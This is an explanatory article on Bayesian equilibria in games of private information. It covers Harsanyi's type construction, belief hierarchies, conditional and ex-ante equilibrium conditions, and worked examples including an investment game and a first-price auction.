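# Bayesian equilibria in games of private information

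## What does a player know and believe in a game of private information?

In a game of private information, several people or firms make choices that affect one another, and at least one of them knows something relevant that the others do not. A bidder at an auction knows what a painting is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to the other bidders. An oil company has the results from its own test well but not from its rival's. Game theorists usually call such situations Bayesian games, because the players use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out what their own information implies. The usual prediction of how people will play is a Bayesian equilibrium, a set of plans, one per player, in which each player does the best she can expect to do given what she knows and everyone else's plan.

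### Players, actions and payoffs

In a game, each player chooses from a set of actions. Once everyone has chosen, each player gets a payoff (or utility), a number that measures how much she likes the outcome. Her payoff depends on everyone's actions, not only her own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Each player gets 3 from up and left, 1 from down and right, and 0 from the other two combinations. Ann can't see Bob's move, so she has to judge how likely he is to go left. Her expected utility from an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If she gives left a probability of 1/2, the expected utility of up is 1/2 × 3 = 3/2 and that of down is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. If she gives left a probability of only 1/6, up is worth 1/2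 and down is worth 5/6, so she should choose down. Up is better when the probability she gives left is above 1/4, and down is better when it is below.

A player's best response is an action that maximises their expected utility given what the others do. *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* (Gul, 1997) defines a Nash equilibrium as a profile of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Up with left is a Nash equilibrium. So is down with right, because neither player gains by switching alone, even though both would prefer up with left.

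### The regress of beliefs, and the lottery that tames it

In Ann and Bob's game, the players are unsure only of each other's moves. The payoffs are common knowledge, which means that each player knows both sets of payoffs, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Morris (2018), in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, uses chess and poker to show how far the early theory reached. Chess players see everything, while poker players can't see each other's cards but all know the rules and the deck, so each knows exactly what she is ignorant of. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded modern game theory, covered games like poker but went no further. They thought they had to assume players "completely informed about the physical characteristics of the situation".

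Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial resources. Firm 1's best price depends on what firm 2 will charge, so firm 1 needs a belief about firm 2's costs. But firm 2's price also depends on what firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about that belief. Because firm 2 reasons the same way, firm 1 must also consider what firm 2 thinks firm 1 thinks about firm 2's costs, and there is no natural place to stop. With n players, each has n − 1 first-order beliefs and (n − 1)² second-order beliefs, or 9 and 81 when there are ten players. Each higher-order belief is a probability distribution over probability distributions. Harsanyi granted that Robert Aumann had shown how to define such objects properly, but still thought any theory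 built on them would be hopelessly cumbersome.

His solution was to replace the original game with one in which chance moves first. For the price war he used four chance events, two for each firm. One fixes the firm's costs and finances, and the other fixes how much it finds out about its rival. Both firms know the joint probability distribution of all four events. Each firm sees the outcomes of its own two events, which make up its type, and then sets its price. Both firms now know the rules of the game and lack only the results of some chance moves, like poker players who haven't seen the other hands. Game theory already had tools for games of this kind.

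The model still contains the regress of beliefs about beliefs, but nobody has to write it out. A firm that knows the joint distribution and its own type can work out what the other firm probably believes, what the other firm probably believes about it, and so on to any depth. The substitution is legitimate only if the firm's actual beliefs equal the conditional probabilities it would compute from the lottery after seeing its type. Some sets of beliefs fail this test, and theorists still disagree about whether to assume that everyone's beliefs come from one shared distribution.

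Harsanyi also argued that other kinds of uncertainty can be treated as uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose an army doesn't know how many guns the enemy has. One can describe this as uncertainty about which actions the enemy has available (firing 500 guns may be impossible), or about what happens when the enemy fires, say, half of its guns. The first description also reduces to uncertainty about payoffs, because an action that a player cannot take is equivalent, for the analysis, to one with a payoff so terrible that he never takes it.

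The lottery is a fiction. It is an odd one if a player's type includes her tastes or character because, taken literally, it implies that she exists for a moment before learning what they are. The German game theorist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a version that avoids this by treating each possible type as a separate player. If two players have two possible types each, four people take part. Each chooses an action knowing her own type, and a lottery then picks one person for each original player whose choice will count. Harsanyi regarded the two versions as essentially equivalent and kept both because each has its uses.

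Gul notes that statisticians knew models of this kind before Harsanyi, and that William Vickrey had used one to study auctions. Harsanyi added the argument that every case of unequal information can be modelled this way, and a way to combine such models with Nash's idea of equilibrium. Economists were slow to adopt his approach. In Gul's account, Michael Spence, in his work on job-market signalling, and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, in theirs on insurance, struggled in the 1970s with difficulties that Harsanyi had already resolved in the 1967 paper and its two sequels.

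### The terms, and the three stages

The *state* consists of the facts that affect payoffs and that perhaps no player fully knows, such as the strength of demand or whether there is oil in the ground. A *signal* is what a player privately observes before she acts. Her *type* is everything she privately knows when she acts, including the beliefs that this knowledge gives her. In the simplest games, her type is just her signal. In the price war, a firm's type is richer because it includes the firm's costs, its finances and whatever it has discovered about its rival. Morris compares a type to a hand in poker, which is a good comparison because a player who holds two aces knows both her own cards and that the others are less likely to hold aces.

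A *prior* is the probability distribution over states and types that a player holds before she sees any signal. If all players have the same prior, it is called a *common prior*. A *belief* is the probability distribution that a particular type of a player holds over the state and the other players' types after she sees her signal. She forms it by conditioning the prior on her type, which means discarding everything inconsistent with that type and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Rescaling divides by the prior probability of her type, so to avoid division by zero, *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli 2023) requires each player's prior to give each of her own types positive probability.

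A *strategy* is a rule that specifies what a player does for each type she might be. For example, a player who gets either good or bad news, and can either invest or stay out, has four strategies if she doesn't randomise: always invest, never invest, invest only after good news, or invest only after bad news. Her strategy has to cover the types she isn't as well as the one she is, because the other player doesn't know her type and has to consider what each possible type would do in order to choose well.

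Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of course notes, divides such a game into three stages according to who knows what:

| Stage | What a player knows | How she evaluates a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | No one's type, not even her own | Average payoff over all types, her own included (ex-ante expected utility) |
| Interim | Her own type only | Average payoff under that type's beliefs (conditional, or interim, expected utility) |
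| Ex post | Everything | The payoff itself |

In the Brown University notes, the players' types and actions fully determine the payoffs, so a player who knows all the types has no uncertainty left. In many games, the types leave some doubt about the state, so knowing "everything" means knowing the state too. The meaning of "interim" also varies between fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "ex interim" for the stage when players have made their choices but haven't yet learned what the others chose.

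Of the three stages, the interim stage is the one at which players make their decisions. Harsanyi pointed out that a player always knows her own type by the time she chooses, so she bases her choice on her expected utility conditional on that type.

### The signals in the investment game

Two players are each deciding whether to invest in a project. The state is good or bad, with probability 1/2 each. Each player privately sees a signal, g (good news) or b (bad news), which is right with probability 3/4. The errors are independent given the state. In a good state, for example, one player wrongly sees b with probability 1/4 whether or not the other does. Both players know all of this.

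Multiplying these probabilities gives the common prior. For example, the probability that the state is good and both players see g is 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/32.

| State | Both see g | She sees g, he sees b | She sees b, he sees g | Both see b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9/32 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 1/32 |
| Bad | 1/32 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 9/32 |

Now suppose she sees g. The last two columns are out. What remains adds up to 1/2, so she divides each remaining entry by 1/2, and that is all there is to Bayes' rule here. Her belief is then:

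- good state, and he sees g: 9/16
- good state, and he sees b: 3/16
- bad state, and he sees g: 1/16
- bad state, and he sees b: 3/16

The first two lines add up to 12/16, so she thinks there is a 3/4 probability that the state is good. The first and third add up to 10/16, so she thinks there is a 5/8 probability that he also saw g.

After seeing g, she puts the chance that he also saw g at 5/8, up from 1/2 before she saw anything. Her signal has no influence on his, but both depend on the state, so hers is evidence about his. Seeing g raises her probability of the good state to 3/4. He sees g with probability 3/4 in the good state and 1/4 in the bad one, so the chance that he saw g is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. If someone told her the state, she would put that chance at 3/4 in the good state and 1/4 in the bad one, whatever she had seen herself.

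She uses the 3/4 to judge the project and the 5/8 to predict what he will do, since his action will depend on what he saw. The chance that the state is good and he has also seen g is 9/16, not the 15/32 she would get by multiplying 3/4 by 5/8, because he is more likely to see g when the state is good. A player who ignores this connection will misjudge any plan whose payoff depends on both.

If the players could see both signals, they would assign the good state probability (9/32) / (9/32 + 1/32) = 9/10 after two g's and 1/10 after two b's. After one of each, the probability would return to 1/2, since two equally reliable signals that disagree cancel out. Her own belief of 3/4 after seeing g is the weighted average over the two cases she can't tell apart, 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/4. Some doubt about the state remains even when both signals are known, so this is not yet the ex-post stage.

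Gul gives an example in which the two kinds of information favor different bets. Two gamblers can bet that a die roll is high (4, 5 or 6) or low (1, 2 or 3). The first learns whether the roll is odd or even, and the second learns whether it is prime. Suppose the roll is 2. The first gambler learns that it is even, so she knows it is 2, 4 or 6 and gives high a probability of 2/3. She gives a probability of only 1/3 to the second gambler having learned that the roll is prime. But if she then found out that he was betting low, she would conclude that he had learned it was prime. Since 2 is the only even prime, she would switch to betting low.

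A player can also use the same table to calculate her beliefs about the other player's beliefs. In the investment game, a player who has seen g thinks there is a 5/8 chance that the other player assigns probability 3/4 to the good state, and a 3/8 chance that he assigns it 1/4. At the next level, she knows that he assigns probability 5/8 to her having seen g if he saw g, and 3/8 if he saw b. She can calculate any higher level the same way, with eight numbers and some division.

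### Types as whole hierarchies of beliefs

A small table of types therefore generates an endless hierarchy of beliefs for each player. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that, under mild technical conditions, the converse also holds. Any hierarchy comes from some set of types, provided that it is coherent, meaning that its levels don't contradict one another. (In the investment game, her joint belief about the state and his beliefs has to give the good state the same 3/4 as her belief about the state alone.) They gathered all the coherent hierarchies into a single "universal" type space, where a type is a probability distribution over the state and the other players' types. This definition is mathematically sound, although it looks circular, and it lets a type stand for a player's entire hierarchy of beliefs. *Data as Commodity* (2025) calls the universal space the correct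 general answer but useless for computation. Applied work uses small sets of types instead, and Morris objects that this implicitly brings back the strong common-knowledge assumptions that the universal space had made unnecessary. The investment game is open to this objection because each player is certain that the other's signal is right exactly three times in four.

Even a full hierarchy of beliefs can leave out something that matters for behaviour. *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability* (Ely and Pęski, 2006) gives an example in which each of two players has a type of +1 or −1, drawn independently and with equal probability, and the state is the product of the two types. Each player thinks the two states equally likely whatever her type, and everyone knows this, so the hierarchies are the same as if nobody had any private information. Each player can take a safe action that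 pays 0 or one of two risky actions. The risky actions pay each player 1 if they match in state +1 or differ in state −1; otherwise, a player who takes a risky action loses 10. With these types, there is an equilibrium in which +1 types take the first risky action, −1 types take the second, and both players always earn 1. Without the types, a risky action has at best an even chance of success, for an expected payoff of −4.5, so both players stay safe. The two situations differ because a player who could also see the other's type would know the state in the first but would still think both states equally likely in the second.

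## How is the equilibrium condition written for a player who has seen her signal?

Once a player has seen her signal, she only has to choose an action. She can rank her actions if she can assign each one an expected payoff, and the equilibrium condition compares these payoffs separately for each type.

Take a game with two players. Call her type t₁, his type t₂ and the state θ, and write s₂ for his strategy, so that s₂(t₂) is what he does if his type is t₂. If she takes action a, her conditional expected utility is

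U₁(a | t₁) = Σ p₁(θ, t₂ | t₁) × u₁(a, s₂(t₂), θ, t₁, t₂)

where the sum runs over every combination of a state and a type of his. For each combination, she works out what he would do, looks up her payoff, and multiplies it by the probability that she gives to that combination. In a game with more players, t₂ and s₂ stand for the types and strategies of everyone else.

The strategies s₁ and s₂ are a Bayesian equilibrium if

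U₁(s₁(t₁) | t₁) ≥ U₁(a | t₁) for every type t₁ and every action a

and the same holds for him with the roles swapped. The probabilities p₁ are her belief. His strategy s₂ enters as her conjecture, meaning what she expects each of his types to do, and in equilibrium that conjecture is correct. The only thing she varies is her own action. She compares single actions, not whole strategies, because what she would have done with some other signal no longer affects her payoff.

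The condition assumes that her conjecture about his action is correct. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, point out that she can't check whether the action she expects from him is best for him unless she knows what he believes. She would know in a setting they describe, where each role has a large population, everyone knows what fraction of each population has which characteristics, and chance draws one person from each. Both players can then base their beliefs on the same public statistics. Outside settings like this, the assumption needs some other justification.

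### Solving the investment game

In the investment game, waiting gives a payoff of 0. Investing gives 4 in the good state and −2 in the bad one, and a player who invests gets 3 less if the other player invests too. Suppose the second player invests only after seeing the signal g. If the first player has also seen g, her belief and her payoffs from investing are as follows.

| State | His signal | Her belief | What he does | Her payoff from investing |
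|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | g | 9/16 | Invests | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Good | b | 3/16 | Waits | 4 |
| Bad | g | 1/16 | Invests | −2 − 3 = −5 |
| Bad | b | 3/16 | Waits | −2 |

Weighting each payoff by her belief gives (9 + 12 − 5 − 6)/16 = 0.625, so she should invest. A quicker calculation takes the value of the project alone, 3/4 × 4 − 1/4 × 2 = 2.5, and subtracts her expected loss from a 5/8 chance of losing 3, which gives 2.5 − 3(5/8) = 0.625.

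If she has seen b, the good state has probability 1/4 and the project alone is worth −0.5. The chance that he has seen g, and so invests, is 3/8. Investing is worth −0.5 − 3(3/8) = −1.625, so she should wait. The game is the same from his side, so "invest only on g" is a best reply to itself, and both players using it is a Bayesian equilibrium.

The quick calculation works because her payoff is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on his action. If the loss of 3 applied only in the good state, she would need the probability that the state is good and he has seen g, which is 9/16. Her expected payoff from investing would then be 2.5 − 3(9/16), or about 0.81.

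Her best reply depends on his whole strategy, including what he would do after the signal he didn't get, because she doesn't know which signal he saw. Suppose he saw g and is about to invest. If his strategy is to invest after either signal, she expects to lose the 3 for certain, and investing is worth 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 to her. If his strategy is to invest only after g, investing is worth 0.625 to her. The two strategies differ only in what he does after b, but she invests only against the second. His best reply depends on her whole strategy for the same reason.

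In this game the players can work out each other's plans by eliminating bad choices. After seeing b, a player gets −0.5 from investing if the other player stays out, and less if he might invest, so a b-type waits whatever she thinks he will do. A g-type who knows that the other player is rational can therefore conclude that he invests only after g, if at all. Investing is then worth at least 2.5 − 3(5/8) = 0.625 to her, so she invests. Investing after g and waiting after b is therefore the only equilibrium, even if types can randomise. Without first ruling out investment by a b-type, the g-type could reasonably fear that the other player would invest after either signal, in which case she would do better to wait.

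Suppose she forgets that her signal is evidence about his and keeps her initial probability of 1/2. After g, she would use 1/2 instead of 5/8 and value investing at 2.5 − 3(1/2) = 1, which is 60 percent too high. After b, she would value it at −2 instead of −1.625. Neither mistake changes her choice with these payoffs, but the first would if the loss from investing together were 4.5. Against a player who invests only on g, she would then calculate 2.5 − 4.5(1/2) = 0.25 after g and invest, when the true value is 2.5 − 4.5(5/8), or about −0.31. The true value is lower because her good signal makes it more likely that he has one too, and so more likely that they both invest.

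### How much depends on the beliefs

Some games can be solved without probabilities. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, each of two players gets an envelope with a prize of 1, 2 or 3 thousand euros, looks inside, and can pay a small fee to offer a swap. The swap happens only if both offer. A player with 3 never offers, since she can't end up with more than she has. A player with 2 knows this, so the best he could hope for is another 2, minus the fee, and he doesn't offer either. A player with 1 could then only swap with another 1, so nobody offers, whatever they believe about how the prizes are distributed.

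In the investment game, by contrast, a b-type waits because she gives the good state a probability of only 1/4. If she were free to believe anything, she might be sure of the good state and invest. Battigalli and colleagues state a general result along these lines. When players may hold any beliefs about the state and about one another's information, the choices that survive repeated elimination are exactly those that are equilibrium choices under some specification of those beliefs. So unless the modeller specifies these beliefs, Bayesian equilibrium predicts nothing beyond what follows from the players being rational, believing one another to be rational, and so on.

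One player's beliefs can also change the action of another player who already knows the state. Rowena knows whether the state is A or B, and Colin doesn't. Rowena chooses a or b, and Colin chooses c or d. In state A, Rowena always does better with a, and Colin then gets 1 from d and 0 from c. In state B, Colin gets 1 from c and 0 from d whatever Rowena does. Rowena's payoff in state B is 1 if she plays a and he plays c, 2 if she plays b and he plays d, and 0 otherwise.

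Colin plays d if he thinks state A is more likely than B, and c if he thinks it is less likely. In state B, Rowena should play b if he plays d and a if he plays c, so her best choice depends on what he believes, even though she knows all the payoffs. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to give state A a probability of 3/4 or 1/3. Colin then has two types, which differ only in their beliefs. The 3/4 type plays d, which gives him an expected payoff of 3/4, against 1/4 for c. The 1/3 type plays c, which gives him 2/3, against 1/3 for d. In state B, Rowena expects 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 from a and 1/2 × 2 = 1 from b, so she plays b.

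No common prior could produce these beliefs. Rowena thinks Colin's two types are equally likely in either state, so she treats his type as independent of the state, but his two types disagree about how likely each state is. The equilibrium condition still works because it uses only the players' conditional beliefs. Battigalli and colleagues construct a separate prior for each player that generates the right beliefs, but they treat these priors as a mathematical convenience.

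Kojevnikov and Song (2026), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, leave priors out of the definition. Each player has a belief map, a function that gives her belief about the state and the other players' types for each of her possible types. This affects how strict the condition has to be when types lie on a continuum, where any single type can have probability zero. Authors who assume a common prior often let the inequality fail for a set of types with total probability zero. Without a common prior, nothing determines which sets of types can be ignored, so Kojevnikov and Song require the inequality to hold for every type.

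### Bidding in a first-price auction

Auctions are the classic case with a continuum of types. Two bidders want one painting. Each knows what it is worth to her, and the two values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder gets the painting and pays what she bid. A bidder's type is her value. Because the values are independent, all of a bidder's types have the same belief about her rival.

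To calculate her expected payoff she needs a conjecture about his strategy. Suppose she guesses that he bids half his value. A bid of b then beats him if his value is below 2b, which has probability 2b as long as b is no more than 1/2. (She never needs to bid more than 1/2, since he never does.) If her value is v, she gains v − b when she wins and nothing when she loses, so her conditional expected utility is

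(v − b)(2b)

Its derivative with respect to b is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2. So she should also bid half her value, which matches the guess, and bidding half is therefore an equilibrium. For example, a bidder with a value of 0.8 who bids 0.4 wins with probability 0.8 and expects to gain 0.32. If she bids 0.3, she keeps more when she wins but wins less often, and expects to gain 0.30. If she bids 0.5, she is sure to win but also expects to gain 0.30.

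If he bids some other fraction k of his value, a bid of b wins with probability b/k, so k only rescales her expected gain. Her best bid is still half her value, unless that exceeds k, in which case a bid of k is best because it already wins for certain. Battigalli and colleagues do the calculation for n bidders. The chance of beating all the others is then (b/k)^(n − 1), and the best bid is (n − 1)/n of one's value, so with ten bidders each bids 90 percent of their value. Guessing a rule and checking it this way proves that it is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

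### Each type as a separate player

Harsanyi considered two ways of writing down a game in which each player's strategy is a rule covering all her types. The normal form, the usual one in game theory, lists the strategies and each player's expected payoff averaged over all types, but not the types themselves. The semi-normal form, as he called it, also includes the types and their probabilities, and it gives each player's expected payoff conditional on her own type. In the investment game, the semi-normal form would show that "invest only on g" is worth 0.625 to a player who has seen g and 0 to one who has seen b. The normal form would show only the average, 0.3125.

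Harsanyi preferred the semi-normal form because players know their types when they choose. The normal form has the same equilibria, except for what players do at types of probability zero. But Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, warned that the normal form can mislead when theorists apply other solution concepts to it, such as those for bargaining. In that form, players commit to a whole strategy before they know their types, when in fact they commit only afterwards.

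Selten's version of the game makes the conditional view literal by treating each type as a separate player. The investment game then has four players: her g-type, her b-type, his g-type and his b-type. A player whom the lottery doesn't pick gets 0. Her g-type has a 1/2 chance of being picked, so her expected payoff from investing is half of 0.625. Harsanyi noted that this doesn't affect her choice, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best. He added that dividing each payoff by the probability of being picked undoes the change. Selten also pointed out to him that this version works even when the players' beliefs don't come from a common prior. Rowena and Colin's game, for instance, can also be turned into a four-player game.

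A Bayesian equilibrium of the original game is then a Nash equilibrium among the types. This has been useful for computation, because with two original players the new game has a simple structure. Her g-type is never in the game at the same time as her b-type and faces only one of his types at a time, so her expected payoff is a sum with one term for each of his types. If her g-type invests, his g-type contributes 5/8 × (3.4 − 3) = 0.25, where 3.4 is what the project alone is worth when both signals are g. His b-type waits and contributes 3/8 × 1 = 0.375. The total is again 0.625.

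In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is the sum of her payoffs from separate two-player games. Howson and Rosenthal (1974), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Finite Two-Person Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that the Bayesian equilibria of any finite two-player game are the Nash equilibria of a polymatrix game whose players are the types, so methods for solving polymatrix games can find them. If each original player has ten types and two actions, each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, and the normal form is a table with over a million cells. The polymatrix game has twenty players but can be described with 100 tables of four cells each. With three or more original players, this construction usually fails because a type's payoff can depend on which types of two other players occur together.

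Even so, large games remain hard to solve, so computer scientists also look for approximate equilibria, in which no type could gain more than a small amount ε by acting differently. Payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the results below let types randomise. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2014) uses the conversion to find an equilibrium with ε slightly above 0.5, which is a large error on this scale. It does so in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) lowers ε from 0.2 to 0.191 when each type has only two actions.

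Such improvements have a limit. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that, for some fixed error above zero, finding an approximate Bayesian equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, even if each player has only 14 actions. Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution, but it may be hard to find, and a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Most researchers expect that no polynomial-time method can solve PPAD-complete problems.

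### Equilibria that need no beliefs about types

In an *ex post equilibrium*, each player's action is a best reply to the others' strategies for every combination of types that could occur. She therefore has no reason to wish she had acted differently once she learns the others' types, as she might if she had only chosen well given her beliefs. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, define this equilibrium for games that have signals but no probabilities attached to them. A player doesn't need to know how likely the others' types are, because her action is a best reply whatever those types are.

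In the investment game, the two signals together don't reveal the state for certain, so the test uses the expected payoff given both signals. "Invest only on g" passes. If both players have seen g, investing is worth 3.4 − 3 = 0.4 to each. If only one player has seen g, investing is worth 1 to her, because the other player waits. A player who has seen b would get −2 from investing if the other player saw g and −1.4 if the other player also saw b, so waiting is right either way. Neither player would want to change her action after hearing the other's signal, though a player who invested would want to if she learned that the state was bad.

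If the loss from investing together rises from 3 to 3.7, however, the game keeps the same Bayesian equilibrium but has no ex post equilibrium. A player who has seen g still expects to gain from investing, since 2.5 − 3.7(5/8) is about 0.19. But if both have seen g, investing is worth 3.4 − 3.7 = −0.3, and each would regret it on learning the other's signal. No other strategies form an ex post equilibrium either. A b-type has to wait in case the other player is also a b-type. A g-type then has to invest in case the other is a b-type, but she would regret investing if he were a g-type.

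In an example from Brown University's notes, one player has two types, T and B, and two actions, C and D. Type T does best with D whatever her opponent does, and type B does best with C. Her opponent gets nothing unless he matches her action, and he can't see her type, so neither action is right in both cases. A Bayesian player in his position would choose based on his belief about her type. He also has two types: one gets 2 from matching on C and 1 from matching on D, and the other gets the reverse. If he thinks T and B are equally likely, each of his types tries for the match that gives him 2. If he were certain enough of either T or B, both of his types would play the same action.

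The first-price auction has the same weakness. A bidder who values the painting at 0.8 and bids 0.4 will regret her bid if she learns that the other bid was 0.1, because she could have won by bidding just above that. Auction designers can remove the regret by changing what the winner pays. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, buyers report what they are willing to pay, and each pays the loss that her presence causes the others. With a single painting, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Her bid then affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so reporting her true value is best for her whatever the others report. This is stronger than ex post equilibrium, which only requires a player's action to be best when the others follow their equilibrium strategies.

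Monderer and Tennenholtz explain why the weaker requirement is still useful. When a seller offers m goods at once, a truthful buyer has to report a value for each of the 2ᵐ possible bundles, which is over a million values for 20 goods. VCG auctions have other ex post equilibria that require far fewer. For instance, the buyers might all treat the 20 goods as five fixed lots and report values only for the 32 combinations of lots. As long as the others keep to the lots, a buyer gains nothing by reporting in more detail, whatever the others' values turn out to be. The drawback is that the goods may not go to the buyers who value them most, since nobody can bid for part of a lot.

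## When do the conditional and the ex-ante conditions give the same equilibria?

In an ex-ante equilibrium, neither player could raise her ex-ante expected utility, the average over all the types she might be, by switching to a different strategy. Some papers, such as *Bayesian games with nested information* (Jacobovic and Solan, 2024), call this a Harsanyi equilibrium. Under this definition, each player chooses her strategy before she sees her signal, although in the game she acts afterwards. Despite this difference in timing, the ex-ante equilibria are exactly the Bayesian equilibria in a finite game where every type has positive probability. The proof is short, but it relies on assumptions that can fail in other games.

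### The proof for finite games

Let P(t₁) be the prior probability that the first player is type t₁. The prior probability of the state θ together with the types t₁ and t₂ is then P(t₁) × p₁(θ, t₂ | t₁). Her ex-ante expected utility weights her payoff in each such combination by this probability and adds up the results. Grouping the terms by her own type gives

V₁(s₁) = Σ P(t₁) × U₁(s₁(t₁) | t₁)

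where the sum runs over her types. What she does as type t₁ affects only the term for t₁. The other player's strategy is fixed and he can't see her type, so a change in what she does after good news has no effect on what she gets after bad news.

If every type maximises her conditional expected utility, each U₁ is as large as it can be, so no other strategy can give a larger sum. Conversely, suppose some type t₁ could gain δ by taking a different action. If the player changes her strategy for that type alone, V₁ rises by P(t₁) × δ. This is positive whenever P(t₁) is, so her original strategy didn't maximise her ex-ante expected utility. The same argument applies to the other player. It also covers types who randomise, because an average over several actions can't be worth more than the best of them. Harsanyi proved the equivalence in the second of his three papers.

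The table gives the first player's ex-ante expected utility in the investment game for every pair of pure strategies. Each entry is the average of her two types' expected utilities, so the entry for "only on g" against itself is 0.625/2 = 0.3125.

| Her strategy | He invests only on g | He always invests | He invests only on b | He never invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on g | 0.3125 | −0.25 | 0.6875 | 1.25 |
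| Always | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Only on b | −0.8125 | −1.75 | −1.1875 | −0.25 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest number in the first column is 0.3125, so "only on g" is a best reply to itself. It is also her best reply to "only on b" and to "never", while her best reply to "always" is "never". No other pair of pure strategies consists of mutual best replies, so the ex-ante condition gives the same equilibrium as the conditional one.

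The proof assumes that a player can change one type's action without changing the others'. A player who had to give a broker a single instruction for both signals could choose only "always invest" or "never invest". If the other player invests only after seeing g, she would choose "never invest", but after seeing g herself she would wish she could invest.

### Types with probability zero

A type with P(t₁) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, so her mistakes don't change the player's ex-ante expected utility. In the first-price auction, the probability that a bidder's value is exactly 0.8 is zero. Suppose she bids half her value except when it is exactly 0.8, in which case she bids 0.9. Her rival never bids more than 0.5, so this type always wins and pays 0.1 more than her value, whereas bidding 0.4 would give her an expected gain of 0.32. Her ex-ante expected utility is the same as if she always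 bid half her value, and so is her rival's best reply. The two strategies still form an ex-ante equilibrium, but they fail the conditional test for that one type.

This mistake is harmless because both bidders give it probability zero. Such a mistake can matter a lot if the players have different priors. Suppose the first player in the investment game is certain in advance that she will see g, while the second player still thinks she is equally likely to see g or b. If she did see b, she would give the good state a probability of 1/4, as before. Under her prior, "always invest" is as good ex ante as "invest only on g". If she always invests, investing is worth −0.5 to the second player after g and −3.5 after b, so he never invests. Investing is then optimal for her after g, with an expected payoff of 2.5.

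These strategies satisfy the ex-ante condition when each player uses their own prior, but they fail the conditional one because her b-type would lose 0.5 by investing. In the only Bayesian equilibrium, he invests after g. Here he stays out because of what her b-type would do, even though her prior gives that type probability zero. Battigalli's requirement that every type have positive prior probability excludes such cases as well as avoiding division by zero.

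### Approximate equilibria

The two conditions also differ when players are allowed small mistakes. Suppose a player has 100 equally likely types. All but one choose their best action, and the remaining type chooses an action that gives a payoff 10 lower than her best. That type's conditional loss is 10, but the player's ex-ante loss is 10/100 = 0.1. If the analyst tolerates losses of up to 0.1, the strategy satisfies the ex-ante condition but not the conditional one.

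If a type with probability p forgoes δ, the player's ex-ante expected payoff falls by pδ, so an ex-ante equilibrium with tolerance ε allows that type to forgo as much as ε/p. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, types whose combined probability is below ε can do anything. Conversely, if no type forgoes more than ε, the average loss can't exceed ε, so a conditional equilibrium with tolerance ε is also an ex-ante equilibrium with the same tolerance.

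In the investment game, suppose one player invests only after g and the other never invests. The first player is playing a best reply. The second forgoes 0.625 after g and nothing after b, which averages 0.3125. The pair is therefore an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.3125 under the ex-ante condition, but the conditional one requires ε = 0.625.

With n equally likely types, an ex-ante tolerance of ε/n guarantees a conditional tolerance of ε. This conversion doesn't work with a continuum of types, because a group of types who make large mistakes can have arbitrarily small probability. Jacobovic and Solan note that a conditional approximate equilibrium is always an ex-ante one, and that a game constructed by Ziv Hellman shows the converse can fail.

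The appropriate test depends on why the analyst tolerates mistakes. One common reason is that finding a better action takes effort. Suppose this effort is equivalent to losing 1 unit of payoff. A player who knows her type would make the effort to gain 10, but she wouldn't make it before learning her type if the average gain were only 0.1. Players can usually reconsider once they know their types, so the conditional test is normally better. The computational results described earlier use it.

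### Players who don't share a prior

The proof considers one player at a time and never compares the players' priors, so it still works if each player has her own prior. We can construct such a prior by giving each of her types any positive probability and multiplying it by that type's beliefs. In Rowena and Colin's game, Colin's first type believes state A has probability 3/4, and his second type believes it has probability 1/3. If his prior gives each type probability 1/2, the joint probabilities are 3/8 for the first type and state A, 1/8 for the first type and state B, 1/6 for the second type and state A, and 1/3 for the second type and state B. Conditioning on either type recovers that type's beliefs.

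Colin's beliefs don't determine the prior probabilities of his types, so these are arbitrary. In equilibrium, his first type has expected utility 3/4 and his second has 2/3. If the first type has prior probability w, Colin's ex-ante expected utility is 3w/4 + 2(1 − w)/3, which can be anything between 2/3 and 3/4. The same strategy is best for him whatever w is, so w doesn't affect the equilibrium. But w does affect whether he benefits ex ante from a change that gives the first type 1 more and the second type 1 less. He gains if w is above 1/2 and loses if w is below 1/2.

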